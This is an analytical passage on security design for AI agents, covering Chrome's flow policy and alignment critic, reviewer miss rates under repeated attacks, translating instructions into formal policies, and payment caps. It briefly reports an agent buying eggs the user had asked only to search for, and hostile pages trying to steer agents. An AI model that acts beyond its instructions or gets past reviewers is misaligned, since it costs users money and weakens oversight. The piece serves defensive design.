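Google announced a more layered design for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a coarse flow policy as part of this design. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant websites and divides them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Data from the readable sites can pass only to the writable ones. The gating function isn't exposed to untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't directly cause it to add a site. The first version tracked only the writable sites.

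Another model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, for much the same reason that Anthropic's reviewer doesn't receive tool results. The user must also confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent should get permission or let the user complete the step.

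The extra checks matter in cases like Fowler's, where Operator bought eggs he didn't want. A limit on movement between sites would probably have allowed the purchase, because Instacart was a reasonable place to look for eggs. A critic could have flagged that he had asked only for a search, and a confirmation would have given him the chance to refuse. However, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, and Operator failed to pause before buying the eggs.

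### The case for leaving judgement out

A defender of the reduction could use these results to argue that flow rules are the only dependable part of such a system. A flow rule gives the same result every time, can be applied with little knowledge of the task and isn't affected by fatigue. By contrast, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls model reviewers "unpredictably probabilistic", because nobody can specify exactly what they will allow or prove that they will keep to it.

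This matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a reviewer missed 7% of attacks, and each attempt were independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Claude Code limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A correctly enforced flow rule doesn't need this precaution, because it blocks the same forbidden transfer every time.

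The paper also argues that words such as "harmful" and "sensitive" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write a general rule against harmful actions. But the paper's own example, "do not share sensitive data", is a flow rule, so reducing authorization to information flow doesn't avoid the difficulty. The best defense of the reduction is that somebody has often already decided what is allowed. A firm usually knows who may read its ledger, even if it has never defined "sensitive". It may also have a list of invoices approved for payment, but it is much less likely to have a list of records that an assistant may delete while tidying up.

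A predictable rule is useful only if it distinguishes right actions from wrong ones. When the accounts assistant has read only trusted data, ordinary flow labels allow failures B, C and D every time. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is unreliable, but it still stops most of them. Its false alarms may also be tolerable. Suppose one in every 1,000 calls is dangerous and the error rates from Anthropic's real work apply. Among 10,000 calls, the reviewer would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. According to Anthropic, an agent that is wrongly blocked usually just tries another way.

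### Turning a sentence into a policy

It would be better to have a program enforce exactly what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains what this would require. Let N be the user's instructions in ordinary language and P a formal policy. The two match if, for every action *a* and every situation *s* that the agent can reach:

N permits *a* in *s* ⇔ P permits *a* in *s*

A simple program can enforce P once somebody has written it, but it is difficult to establish that P matches N. "Pay the March invoice" could refer to an invoice dated in March or one due in March. If Harlow sends a corrected invoice, the instruction doesn't settle whether the assistant may pay the new amount. A model can choose an interpretation and write it as a precise rule, but that rule will be more precise than what the bookkeeper said.

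Because ordinary language is ambiguous, any automatic check that a policy matches the user's instruction is probabilistic. The paper suggests three lines of research. Policy writers need agreed definitions of the terms in a policy, such as which websites count as trusted. They might also restrict how users phrase instructions or how policies express them, to make the check more reliable. A program that translates instructions into policies should also have a bound on how far its policies can differ from the user's meaning.

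Until researchers have such a bound, perfect enforcement can't give a perfect guarantee, because the policy itself may allow something the user would have forbidden. Enforcing the policy without error doesn't change the probability of that. One advantage of writing the policy first is that a person can read it before the agent acts, but the experiment with user-written policies suggests that people often fail to foresee what their rules will allow.

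### When no check is certain

Some of what the reduction loses may therefore be impossible to recover with certainty. Fixed rules can still stop failures B, C and D without a model to judge what is harmful. The remaining cases include a disputed invoice that the ledger still lists as unpaid, and a blog post that could be a fair complaint or a smear.

For these cases, a firm can use fixed rules to limit what a mistake costs. Suppose a reviewer misses a fraction *m* of wrong payments, and a rule caps each payment at D pounds. The average loss for each wrong payment the assistant attempts is then at most:

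*m* × D

If *m* is 17% and the cap is £1,240, the average loss is at most about £211. If the assistant can spend all £18,600 that the firm owes its suppliers, the average loss can reach £3,162 with the same reviewer. The firm can lower the cap at any time, but it needs better models or more careful people to lower the miss rate.

A cap is less useful when one permitted action can destroy something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a database. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Its study gives little reason to trust routine approval, but a person who examines one important change may do better than someone who has just clicked through 50 prompts. Staging the change would give that person time to examine it, and a backup outside the agent's reach would protect the data if they missed a problem.
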